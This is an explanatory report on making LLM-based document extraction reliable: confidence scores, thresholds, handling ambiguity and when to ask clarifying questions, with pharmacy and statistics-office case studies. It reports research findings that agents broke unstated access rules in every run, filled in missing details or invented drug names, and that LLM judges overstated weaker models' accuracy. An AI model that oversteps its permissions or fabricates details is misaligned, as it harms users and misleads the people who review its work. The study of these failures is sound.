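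A value can be wrong without breaking any validation rule. In *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models*, software validated the models' output against a schema, but the weakest model got only 88.4% of the lesion counts right. A lesion count of 2 has the right form whether the report describes two lesions or three. Someone also has to write and update a rule for each field, and a strict rule will reject some correct invoices, such as one that subtracts a discount between the net amount and the total.

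### Combining the signals

Kumar combines 40 measurements, including token probabilities, OCR confidence, image sharpness, how closely the answers from the two prompts agree, and how far apart those answers are on the page. Kumar trained a classifier to predict errors from these measurements, using 1,072 invoice fields with known answers, and tested it on 267 more. The invoices came from a public collection with 55 kinds of field, and GPT-4o had got about 26% of the fields wrong.

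| Signal | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 |
| Agreement between the two prompts, with training | 0.828 |
| Token probabilities, with training | 0.880 |
| OCR signals, with training | 0.896 |
| Everything except the Mapper prompt, with training | 0.911 |
| Everything, with training | 0.928 |

The table slightly overstates the advantage of the combination, because the top three rows are raw scores and the others used training. Training alone raised the AUC for token probabilities from 0.705 to 0.880, partly because the classifier could use the lowest token probability and the spread as well as the average. An office with a thousand labelled fields could therefore get most of the improvement without a second prompt.

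In the top confidence band, 99.1% of the readings were right. This is impressive for a model that got a quarter of the fields wrong, but the test was small. The model read only about 196 of the 267 fields correctly, so a band that was 99.1% right can have contained only one error. A second error would have lowered the figure to about 98%.

The combined score was good at ranking readings even before it was calibrated, but it typically differed from actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adjusting the scores using separate labelled data reduced that gap to about 3 points. Poor calibration is therefore much easier to fix than poor ranking.

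### From a score to a rule

The add-one rule is a common way to turn a score into a threshold. The operator takes a sample of readings with known answers, tries different thresholds and counts how many readings each would accept and how many of those are wrong. The system then uses the lowest threshold at which

(1 + errors) / (1 + accepted) ≤ target

Suppose that the target is 2%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Add-one estimate | Within 2%? |
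|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 | 1 | 2/101 = 1.98% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 300 | 5 | 6/301 = 1.99% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 400 | 9 | 10/401 = 2.49% | No |

The system would use a threshold of 0.95. To estimate a threshold's error rate, the rule adds one to both the number of errors and the number of accepted readings, which assumes that the next reading will be accepted and wrong. This prevents a threshold from passing on too little evidence. Ten accepted readings without an error give an estimate of 1/11, or 9%. To meet a 2% target, a threshold needs at least 49 accepted readings without an error, which give an estimate of 1/50.

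A rule can't make up for a model that is wrong too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, gives the smallest share of readings that any method must defer. If the model's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, that share is

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For an error rate of 26% and a target of 1%, the formula gives a deferral rate of about 25%. It assumes a perfect score, which would let the system defer only errors, but with real scores the system also defers many correct readings.

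### Where the add-one rule breaks

Gurram tested the rule on the receipts described earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 had worked only from their OCR text, not the images, and got 49% of the fields right by automatic scoring. (Kumar's GPT-4o system got 88.6% right on receipts from the same public collection, but with a different selection of fields and different scoring, so neither figure is a good guide to accuracy on receipts in general.) Gurram split the receipts randomly in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half, with a target of 10%, and measuring the errors on the other. He found that the rule failed in three ways.

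Errors cluster within documents. A faded receipt can cause errors in ten fields at once, so ten fields from one receipt are weaker evidence than ten from different receipts. Gurram estimates that clustering made the sample only about as informative as an unclustered sample half its size. On an earlier batch of 6,901 fields, the rule's error averaged 10.5%, just above the target, but it exceeded 10% in half of the splits.

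Another failure comes from using the same data to train the score and set the threshold. A flexible score partly memorises the fields it was trained on, so it looks better on them than it will on new ones. When the same data was used for both, the system accepted 41.6% of the fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error exceeded the target in 95% of the splits. When Gurram trained the score on some receipts and set the threshold on others, the system accepted 26.6% of the fields, and 9.2% of those were wrong. A simple score with five parameters was barely affected, so an office might notice the problem only after moving to a more flexible one.

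When readings have tied scores, a threshold must accept all of them or none. Gurram discovered this problem by accident when one of his five signals failed during processing and came out as zero for every field. The remaining signals were coarse, so large groups of fields had identical scores. The smallest group that any threshold could accept contained 245 fields with an error rate of 11.4%, so the system could accept nothing. Stated confidence is prone to ties because models tend to output round numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different values on these receipts.

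With the faults corrected, coverage depends on how strong a guarantee the operator wants:

| Guarantee that error stays within 10% | Coverage | Average error | Splits over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| With 90% confidence, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| With 90% confidence, treating each receipt as one unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

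By Kotte's formula, even a perfect score could have accepted only about 54% of these fields, so accepting 31.8% is better than it looks. But an office that calibrated its system once this way would have had nearly an even chance of exceeding 10% error. Recalibrating regularly would bring its error rate closer to the average over time. The strictest guarantee is the only one whose assumptions fit documents, but it's hardly usable with 800 receipts. It accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits, and its 2.0% error rate counts those splits as zero error.

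The automatic scoring wrongly rejected some correct readings (21% of those it marked wrong were right), so the thresholds were stricter than they needed to be. Kumar works for Perfios and Gurram for Zasti AI, both companies in this business. Gurram's paper is more convincing because it reports the failures in detail and includes a check by human annotators.

### When forms, wording or models change

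All of these guarantees assume that future documents resemble the ones in the sample. Harikrishnan and colleagues at the company Quantiphi tested what happens when they don't. On familiar kinds of document, 94.5% of the values that scored at least 0.90 were right. On a new type of form, a notice that large shareholders file, this fell to 81.9% at the same threshold. Accepting every value on that form would have given 77.2%, so the threshold improved accuracy by only 4.7 percentage points. The AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.61. On another new form, 97.7% of the accepted values were right, but the system accepted only 16% of all values.

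The signals from inside the model degraded most with the change. They predicted errors in the location of values very well on familiar documents, but on the new forms the system did better with only token probabilities and a simple comparison with the OCR text. The model still contained the information, because a classifier trained on the new form could find it. About 120 labelled fields from each new form were enough to raise the AUC of the location score from 0.64 to 0.91 on one and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the other.

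A document's wording also affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Shrestha and Kim found that GPT-4.1's token probabilities were generally too low on drug labels, which use standard regulatory language, and too high on chest X-ray reports, which are full of shorthand and hedging. With a 5% limit on errors and one threshold for each kind of document, the system could accept nearly everything from the labels and nothing from the reports. A hospital that used the labels' threshold on the reports would accept far too many errors.

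Changing the model can make the threshold unreliable even if the documents stay the same. When Harikrishnan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash, the model that extracts the values, with the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5, the AUC on familiar documents hardly changed. But the error rate among values scored at least 0.90 rose from 5.5% to 9.6%, and coverage fell from 45% to 35%. Simsa and colleagues warn of "prompt drift", where a prompt that worked well gets worse results after a model update. If a supplier can update the model without notice, the office may not know that it needs to recheck the threshold.

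Kotte tested smaller open-weight models on 16 moves from one dataset to another where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. The threshold from the old dataset failed to meet the target in 14 of them. Continuously adjusting the threshold in response to feedback worked well when the data changed gradually, but didn't fix the problem after these abrupt moves. A monitor that received the right answer for every reading, including the deferred ones, correctly certified none of the 16, but few offices could supply that many answers.

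A precaution that takes less work is to check a random sample of accepted readings. An office that checks 200 a month should find about two errors if the error rate is 1% and about ten if it has risen to 5%, so it would probably notice that rise within a month. A rise from 1% to 2% would produce about four errors, which could easily be chance, and the office would need several months of samples to be sure. It should also check a fresh sample before it relies on an old threshold for a new form or a new model.

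Having another language model check the readings would save labour but would tend to hide errors. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. Errors that both models share would then count as correct readings in the sample, so the add-one rule would set the threshold too low.

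## What should happen when the text itself is ambiguous?

Suppose an invoice gives its due date as 05/06/2026. An American supplier would mean 6 May and a British one 5 June, and nothing else on the page shows where this supplier is. Even a better model couldn't determine the date from the page alone. A model may still give one of the dates a score of 0.98 because most of the invoices it has seen used that format.

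Passing an invoice with an ambiguous date to a clerk helps only if the clerk has information that the model lacks. Suppose 60% of the office's suppliers are British and write the day first, while the rest write the month first. A clerk who sees only the same page and picks the likelier date will be wrong 40% of the time, just like the model, and the office will have paid for the review. The clerk needs the supplier's earlier invoices or its phone number.

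A model can also miss an ambiguity because it can find only one of the meanings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) calls all the alternatives that a text admits "world ambiguity" and those that a particular model can find "model ambiguity". A better model may find more of the alternatives, so it may be right to escalate texts that a weaker model answered with confidence.

### Five kinds of ambiguity

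| Kind | Example | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "MS" on a drug order | Morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate |
| Scope | "10% off chairs and desks over £200" | Whether the £200 minimum applies to chairs |
| Missing value | An invoice for 1,488.00 with no currency | Which currency to pay in |
| Contradiction | A prescription with "once daily" in one field and "take twice daily" in the notes | Which one the prescriber meant |
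| Vague standard | "Apply sparingly" | How much cream to use |

Software causes some of the contradictions. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* describes systems whose drop-down menus forced prescribers to choose directions they didn't intend. The prescribers then explained what they meant in a notes field. These notes often didn't match the directions, and pharmacy staff sometimes missed them. When the two conflict in this way, the note is probably the better guide, but a program can't determine that from the words alone.

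Even the writer of a vague standard may not know exactly what it requires. A doctor who writes "apply sparingly" probably has no number of grams in mind. The kinds of ambiguity can overlap, though. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) classes a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database as missing information because it gives no time limit, but "quick" is also a vague standard until somebody sets a limit.

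### One direction, 4 to 12 tablets

"Take 1 to 2 tablets every 4 to 6 hours as needed" is an ordinary direction for a painkiller. The prescriber leaves the choice to the patient on purpose. With 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen), a patient who takes them around the clock could arrive at any of these daily totals:

| | Every 6 hours | Every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tablet | 4 tablets (2 g) | 6 tablets (3 g) |
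| 2 tablets | 8 tablets (4 g) | 12 tablets (6 g) |

The usual limit for an adult is 4 g a day, so a patient can follow the direction exactly and take 50% more than is safe. With 325 mg tablets, the most the direction allows would be 3.9 g, which is within the limit. Whether the wording needs attention therefore depends on the product.

A program that must produce a single daily dose may hide the ambiguity. *Complexities and approaches for deriving longitudinal daily morphine milligram equivalents* lists the assumptions researchers made when converting opioid prescriptions into daily doses. They assumed that patients took "as needed" drugs at the maximum frequency, which affected 59.5% of prescriptions, and that patients given a range took the lowest dose, which affected 5.3%. These assumptions would turn the paracetamol direction into one tablet every four hours, or 3 g a day, and a safety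 check would not flag that dose. Such assumptions may be tolerable in research, where researchers state them and no patient acts on the result.

*Modelling and extraction of variability in free-text medication prescriptions* describes a safer design that stores both the minimum and maximum dose instead of choosing one. A program that also stores both intervals can calculate the 12 tablets by multiplying the largest dose by the highest frequency.

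### Ask only if the answer would change the action

A system should escalate when the plausible readings lead to different actions, and act when they lead to the same one. If an office pays every invoice within a week of receiving it, it doesn't matter whether "30 days" runs from the invoice date or the delivery date. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses the value of information to make this point, arguing that a question has no value if its answer wouldn't change what the system believes, what it may do, or how good each action is. OpenAI (2025) similarly instructs its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

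Different actions are a reason to consider asking, but the difference also has to be worth the trouble. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts the cost of the question from its expected benefit:

net value = expected utility after the answer − expected utility of acting now − cost of asking

Suppose the invoice with the unclear date arrives on 1 May. If the office pays on 5 June, there is a 40% chance that the supplier meant 6 May and the office will owe a late fee of 50, so the expected cost is 20. If it pays by 6 May, there is a 60% chance that the supplier meant 5 June and the office will lose 5 in interest, so the expected cost is 3. A phone call would settle the date but cost 4, which is more than the 3 it would save, so the office should pay early without asking. If early payment would lose 500 in interest, and the late fee were correspondingly larger, the office should call.

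An action that is acceptable under every reading can thus be better than a question. For the paracetamol, that action would be adding "no more than 8 tablets in 24 hours" to the label. But the prescriber didn't write that limit, so the system should ask a pharmacist to approve it rather than ask whether the patient should take one tablet or two.

People seem to decide whether to ask a question in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they could achieve if they knew the answer.

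### Finding the readings

To apply the rule, a system first needs a list of possible readings of the text. It can prompt a language model for every meaning a reasonable reader might take, with a rough probability for each. Ranges and missing values have too many possibilities to list, but listing the extremes is often enough, as with the 4 and 12 tablets above.

The system then works out what it would do under each reading. Ordinary code can often do this, for example by computing the payment date or the daily dose. If all the readings lead to the same action, the system acts. If they don't, it looks for an action that suits all of them. If there isn't one, it weighs the burden of asking a person against the expected loss from going ahead.

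A good question distinguishes between the possible readings. If a supplier has written "05/06", "Did you mean 6 May or 5 June?" does this, but the supplier might answer "Please confirm the date" by repeating "05/06". In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a model receives the interpretations with their probabilities and writes several candidate questions. *Value of Information* suggests a way to choose among such candidates: a model simulates the likely answers under each interpretation, and the system asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or asks nothing if no question is worth that burden.

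The list is the weakest part of this procedure, because the system can't ask about a reading that isn't on it. Tang and colleagues check the alternatives by having the model start from a possible answer, write a clarified version of the question that would lead to it, and then answer that version. If the model gets the same answer, the alternative is probably a real one. This should filter out invented meanings, but it can't add a meaning that the model doesn't know.

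Models also identify some kinds of ambiguity more easily than others. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten older models why certain questions were ambiguous. The models cited shared names more often than human annotators did, and unclear scope less often. A prompt could therefore ask about scope explicitly.

### Do models notice, and do they ask?

Researchers have tested language models on ambiguity since at least AmbiEnt (Liu and colleagues, 2023) and CLAMBER (2024). More recent work tests separately whether models notice an ambiguity and whether they act on it. Su and Cardie gave their models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When the prompt contained only the question, even the models that asked most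 often sought clarification only about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. This is worrying for document work, where the model always has a text that seems to contain the answer.

Models used on medical records also rarely decline to answer. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 on questions for a US heart registry, using 25 patients' records. The models had instructions to decline when they weren't confident. Their accuracy was 96% on simple questions about drugs and events but 62% on questions about when something happened, for which a triage note and a billing record may give different times. They declined to answer only 1% of all questions and 4.9% of those about timing.

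Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have more chances to discover that something is missing. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) changed everyday tasks so that the agent had to consult a simulated user.

GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks when it had to work out what to ask the user, and 78.1% when the prompt contained the user's answers. Some agents never detected that information was missing. Others did but made up the missing details, asked a question too vague to answer, or received a good answer and then lost track of an earlier requirement.

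The newest models do much better on at least one such test. Trinh and colleagues took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five facts in each. The agent discovered these problems only as it worked, and could ask a simulated colleague about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. On the test's current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GPT-5.4 scores 9.7, Claude Opus 4.6 38.3, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and Muse Wonder 1.0, the leader, 79.7.

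These agents had instructions to ask when they got stuck. Without such instructions, agents mostly go ahead without asking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, on 48 tasks, each in one complete and six incomplete versions, for a total of 20,160 runs. Success fell from 76.5% with full instructions to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. The agents asked questions in only 13.2% of the runs with an ambiguous goal and 31.8% of those with a missing one. Nobody answered, so some of the failures were agents that had sensibly stopped to wait. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success with a missing goal to 36.6%, so most of the drop would have remained.

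When the instructions left out a rule about what the agents could access or change, the agents asked about it in only 4.9% of runs. They finished 77.5% of these tasks and broke the missing rule every time. Agents can't easily ask about a rule that nothing hints at, so the people who write the instructions have to supply it.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In the same experiment, the larger DeepSeek V4 model asked in 47.3% of the incomplete runs with one agent program and 3.0% with another. An office that wants the system to ask questions should therefore test the whole system, and make comparing readings a required step instead of relying on the model to ask unprompted.

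Higher stakes don't seem to make agents more careful. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested mostly small models on instructions for managing software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems. When they acted on an instruction that named the exact target, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs, compared with only 8.6% when the target was as vague as "the old one". They asked more often as the target became less clear, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. The vaguest statements of purpose gave them nothing so concrete to ask about.

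### Whom to ask

The answer may already be in the office's records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out how long an agent should keep looking. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of finding the answer, the second 21% and the third 14%, so asking soon becomes the better choice. The agent can ask early, carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The model assumes that whatever a search finds is correct, but in a pharmacy, last month's prescription might show the dose that the doctor has just decided to change.

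When the records don't help, the author is usually the best person to ask, because only the author knows what the text was meant to convey. But authors can be hard to reach, may have forgotten what they meant, or can be wrong about the facts, like the prescriber who ordered 5 mL of a tablet.

A domain expert is most useful for ruling readings out, because they know which are normal and which are dangerous. A pharmacist can reject 12 paracetamol tablets a day without calling anyone, and can tell from the rest of an order whether "MS" makes sense as magnesium. But if two doses are both normal, the pharmacist can only guess which one the doctor intended.

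The person affected by the decision often knows facts that other people don't, such as which tablets they have at home, but may be a poor judge of what the text means. *The Prescription of Drug Ontology 2.0 (PDRO)* describes a hypothetical patient who is prescribed a heart drug four times a day. The doctor means every six hours, but the patient takes all four doses between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The patient's morning pulse is still high, so the doctor raises the dose, and the patient's heart then beats too slowly. *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats* found similar mistakes in a test with real people, where 8 of 20 participants in the second round planned unsuitable dosing schedules.

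A patient can therefore answer "How many have you been taking?" much better than "What did your doctor mean?" But when the person affected is also the author, as with a benefit claimant's letter or an interviewee's transcript, the office should ask them what they meant, particularly if one reading would count against them.

### The price of asking and the price of guessing

*Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists’ Clarification Calls* found that staff at four Canadian pharmacies around 2011 made 200 clarification calls for 18,042 new prescriptions, or 1.1%. The calls took an average of 9.1 minutes each, or about 30 hours in total. *Assessment of ePrescription quality* found similar rates at three mail-order pharmacies in 2006, where staff sought clarification of 2.0% of new electronic prescriptions and 1.2% of other new prescriptions.

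These rates are far below the 10% of directions that Yang and colleagues' reviewers flagged as likely to cause confusion or a call. The countries and years differ, but pharmacists probably settle most unclear directions without calling, by using the patient's history or their own knowledge, and sometimes by guessing. If a program in the Canadian pharmacies had flagged 10% of directions and called about each one, it would have made about 1,800 calls and used 274 hours of staff time, not counting the prescribers' time or the patients' wait.

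An agent that asks something it could have looked up also delays questions that only a person can answer. Trinh and colleagues therefore penalise needless questions in one of their scores, which is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were relevant and the share of gaps that the agent asked about. An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five gaps has shares of 8% and 80%, and scores only 14.5%.

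People who get too many requests may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but someone who approves nearly all of them could easily miss one that didn't. A question that asks the person to choose between two dates is harder to answer without reading than a request for approval.

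The harm from guessing is easy to underestimate because nobody records the guess. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies what agents do when information is missing. They may ask and wait, go ahead while asking, go ahead and state their assumption, go ahead without stating it, or silently leave out the part they can't do. Stating an assumption, such as "due date read as 5 June", takes little effort and lets a later reader find any mistake. This is reasonable if someone will see the assumption in time to undo the action. Otherwise the system should ask and wait.

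If a person has to decide, the system can save a round of questions by preparing the alternatives. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that models give several answers, each with the interpretation behind it. A clerk could then see both possible due dates and what the office would do under each.

### When experts disagree

Some texts remain ambiguous even after the right people have read them. An interviewee says "I was fine with it, I suppose", and two researchers code this as acceptance while two others code it as reluctance. The researchers could ask the interviewee what they meant, but the reply would be a new statement made months later, and the researchers might disagree about that too.

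A text can also be hard without being ambiguous. In the heart registry, the models gave the right reason for a patient's visit to the catheterisation laboratory only 12% of the time. Matheson and colleagues argue that if such questions had no settled answer, the two trained readers of the records should have disagreed nearly as often as the models erred, but they agreed on about 98% of answers. However, that figure covers all the questions, and most were easy, so the readers may have agreed much less often on the hardest ones.

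An office can check this by having two people read the same sample independently and measuring how often they agree on each field. If the readers agree but the model is often wrong, the field needs a better model or a human reader. If the readers disagree even with all the relevant records, a better reader won't help. Matheson and colleagues suggest that models should then learn a distribution over the defensible answers instead of a single correct one.

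The office's records should also keep the disagreement. For each disputed passage, the system should store the original words, the defensible readings, how many experts chose each and why, and which one the office acted on. Averaging the votes would lose this information, because two votes for acceptance and two for reluctance would become mild acceptance, which no expert chose. A researcher who has both readings can run the analysis with each, and if the conclusion is the same, nobody needs to settle the dispute.

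If the two codes lead to different actions, someone with authority over the decision has to choose. The record should show the choice as that person's decision, so nobody later mistakes it for something the interviewee said. When the same dispute keeps coming up, the office can adopt a definition, such as a time limit for a "quick" pit stop, and the program can apply it. The definition needs a date, because earlier readings didn't follow it.

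Disagreement among readers also affects how an office sets its threshold for escalation. If only one expert's answers count as correct in the sample, other defensible readings count as errors, and the office will escalate more texts that human reviewers also disagree about.

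## How has this worked in pharmacies and document processing?

Amazon Pharmacy tested MEDIC, one of the better-documented systems, which Pais and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in April 2024. When a technician opens an electronic prescription, MEDIC suggests a direction in standard wording. As the technician types, it flags any difference from what the prescriber wrote. Its models are now old, but the study's main finding is about when a program should stop, which matters with any model.

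MEDIC works in three stages. First, hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge turn abbreviations, jargon and typing errors into plain English. Then a small language model, DistilBERT, picks out the components, such as the verb, dose and frequency. It copies what the prescriber wrote even if that is wrong, so a later check can compare it with the drug. Finally, ordinary code fills in missing components from a drug database where it can, puts everything in order and determines whether to show the technician the result.

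Experts labelled only 1,000 real prescription directions for training. Pais and colleagues recombined the parts of these into 10,000 artificial directions, which raised the model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly identified components) from about 0.70 to over 0.99. The test directions were generated the same way, so the higher score is a poor guide to accuracy on real prescriptions.

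### Five rules for stopping

MEDIC doesn't use a confidence score to decide when to stop. It makes no suggestion if any of five conditions holds:

| Condition | Why MEDIC stops |
|---|---|
| A component conflicts with the drug database | The model has probably misread something, such as "apply" for a tablet |
| A component has several values | MEDIC learned from directions with one value each, unlike "one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime" |
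| There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | Taking, chewing and dissolving a tablet are different instructions |
| There is no frequency | The program can't infer it from the text |
| There is no dose, and the drug is a tablet or capsule | The patient wouldn't know how many to take |

These rules stopped MEDIC in about 20% of cases. The last two detect omissions, which were by far the most common problem in Yang and colleagues' sample of prescriptions. Code can detect an empty field without estimating how sure the model is. Unlike a confidence score of 0.6, it can also show the technician what is missing. Stopping when the text gives several values also makes sense beyond pharmacies. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* found that both clinicians and software coded diagnoses in hospital letters notably better when the text contained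 only one diagnosis.

But rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated. The methotrexate direction that changes from weekly to daily would pass all five rules, unless the database lists the usual frequency for that drug. An operator who wants fewer errors also has to think of another rule, rather than just raise a threshold.

### Why declining cases mattered

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with T5, a language model they trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and pharmacist-verified directions. People reviewed both programs' suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that would have led to a near miss if a technician had used the suggestion.

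T5 made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC overall (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), but only 0.58 times as many (0.33 to 0.92) on the roughly 80% of cases that MEDIC accepted. T5 therefore read ordinary directions better, but made more errors overall because it also wrote directions for the cases that MEDIC declined. Its confidence scores were misleadingly high on those cases, so a confidence threshold would have helped little.

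For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made 58 on the prescriptions MEDIC accepted and 93 on those it declined. The declined prescriptions were a fifth of the total but produced about 60% of T5's errors, and T5's error rate on them was more than six times its rate on the rest. Amazon rounded the share MEDIC accepted, 80%, to the nearest multiple of 20 for confidentiality, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about four to fourteen. On these figures, the best design would use MEDIC's rules to decide whether to act and T5 to write the direction, which would make 58 errors instead of 100.

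The 1.51 figure probably overstates MEDIC's advantage, because the comparison counts no errors for the cases MEDIC declined. A technician has to type those directions and will get some wrong. If technicians made more than 51 errors on those cases, where T5 made 93, the pharmacy would have done better with T5. T5 also had no access to the drug database, which might have prevented some of its errors on the hard cases. Pharmacists also judged how much harm each error could do, and found very few severe errors from either program, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

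General-purpose models did much worse than MEDIC at the time. Claude 2.1, with ten examples in its prompt, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC and 5.87 times as many severe ones. One of its suggestions added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been lethal. Pais and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on ten made-up directions in December 2023. Both invented missing details, such as "by mouth". They did better when the prompt included information about the drug. Current models are far more capable, so the error ratios are only of historical interest.

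### The live trial

Amazon then replaced its existing system, a mixture of rules and machine learning, with MEDIC. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). The share of prescriptions with a suggestion rose by 18.3%, the share of suggestions that technicians adopted rose by 28.5%, and the share of adopted suggestions that they edited fell by 44.3%. If these are relative changes, the share of prescriptions for which technicians adopted a suggestion rose by about 52%.

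The pharmacy also learned from its staff's corrections. If a technician rejected a suggestion, edited it heavily or adopted one that led to a near miss, the case went into a queue for specialists, who looked for the cause and updated the database or the training data.

The trial compared the pharmacy before and after the change, so anything else that changed could explain part of the improvement. Amazon studied its own system and published relative changes instead of rates, so a fall of 33% could be from 3% to 2% of prescriptions or from 0.3% to 0.2%. MEDIC handled only electronic prescriptions with single-line directions, which have one value for each component. These made up over 98% of directions, but the others are more prone to error.

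The measure also counts a near miss only if the pharmacist catches it. If fluent drafts made pharmacists less watchful, near misses would fall while more errors reached patients. The drop in edits doesn't rule this out, since less watchful technicians would edit less too. Pais and colleagues had no patient feedback that could show whether this happened. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers accept a sample of the machine's errors and how often they make correct output wrong. Both figures would have made the 33% much easier to interpret.

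In offline testing, MEDIC's error-flagging function caught 95.1% of 795 past near misses. But pharmacists had already caught all of these errors, so the test couldn't show how well MEDIC catches errors that pharmacists miss, or how often it raises false alarms. Pais and colleagues report that the function performed differently in live use, which they attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data. They give no figure for live performance, partly because technicians keep changing the text as they type.

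A technician and a pharmacist still reviewed every case throughout the trial. The results are therefore good evidence that MEDIC helped with drafting, but they don't show what would happen if the directions it accepted went straight onto labels.

### Rules and look-ups in other drug-safety work

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024), funded by the drug company GSK, tested a stop rule on reports of side effects. A model translated Japanese reports into English, and a program looked up the drug names in both versions and stopped the report if a name appeared in only one. In a random sample of 20 reports, the rule caught every drug name that human reviewers had identified as invented. The model's token-level uncertainty would have been misleading as a warning, because it tended to be higher for the more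 accurate translations.

This was a proof of concept with a weak model. Of the 210 translations that experts reviewed, 59% had errors in drug names and 66% had errors in side effects. The rule could miss a misspelled drug name if the correct spelling also appeared in the translation. A similar check on side effects found many mismatches even in human translations, probably because people often describe side effects in ordinary words. This kind of rule seems to work best for things with standard names, like drugs.

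Hakim and colleagues also argue for stopping some errors before a reviewer sees them, because a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name might later remember it as true. They don't test this, but it is a reason to show no draft when a rule fails, as MEDIC does.

A program can also stop when it lacks the information to judge a case. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on a hospital's own server to check prescriptions for mistakes. The system looks up each drug's package insert by its code and adds the text to the prompt. If it finds no match, it flags the drug for manual review. Adding the inserts reduced the share of prescriptions on which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%.

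Two junior pharmacists classified 97.2% of 213 past prescriptions correctly with this system's help and 82.6% without it. The average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. But the database covered every drug in the sample, so the study didn't test the rule for missing drugs. The study also included no dangerous drug interactions, so we can't tell from it whether the system would catch them.

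### Injury reports that no person codes

Statistics offices offer a better example than pharmacies of a system that acts without a person. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a yearly Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII), which collects about 300,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries. Each description needs up to six codes for details such as the worker's occupation and the injured body part. People assigned all the codes until the 2014 survey, when a program began assigning those for which its confidence exceeded a threshold.

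The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the coverage for each kind of code. This is a selection:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Part of body | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% |

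Coverage fell in 2020 because the bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to a person, since the new disease was not in the program's training data. Once people had coded enough of these cases, the bureau added them to the training data and coverage recovered. Coverage fell again in 2023, when a new classification of injuries required the bureau to convert its old training data. Coverage rose for occupation codes, which belong to a different classification.

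The bureau chose its threshold by experiment. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, by the economist Alexander Measure, describes the method. It tries every threshold, using the program's code above it and the human's code below it, and compares the results with expert answers. The bureau then uses the threshold that gives the best overall quality. This accounts for reviewers' mistakes, as the formula with h does, but not for the cost of their time.

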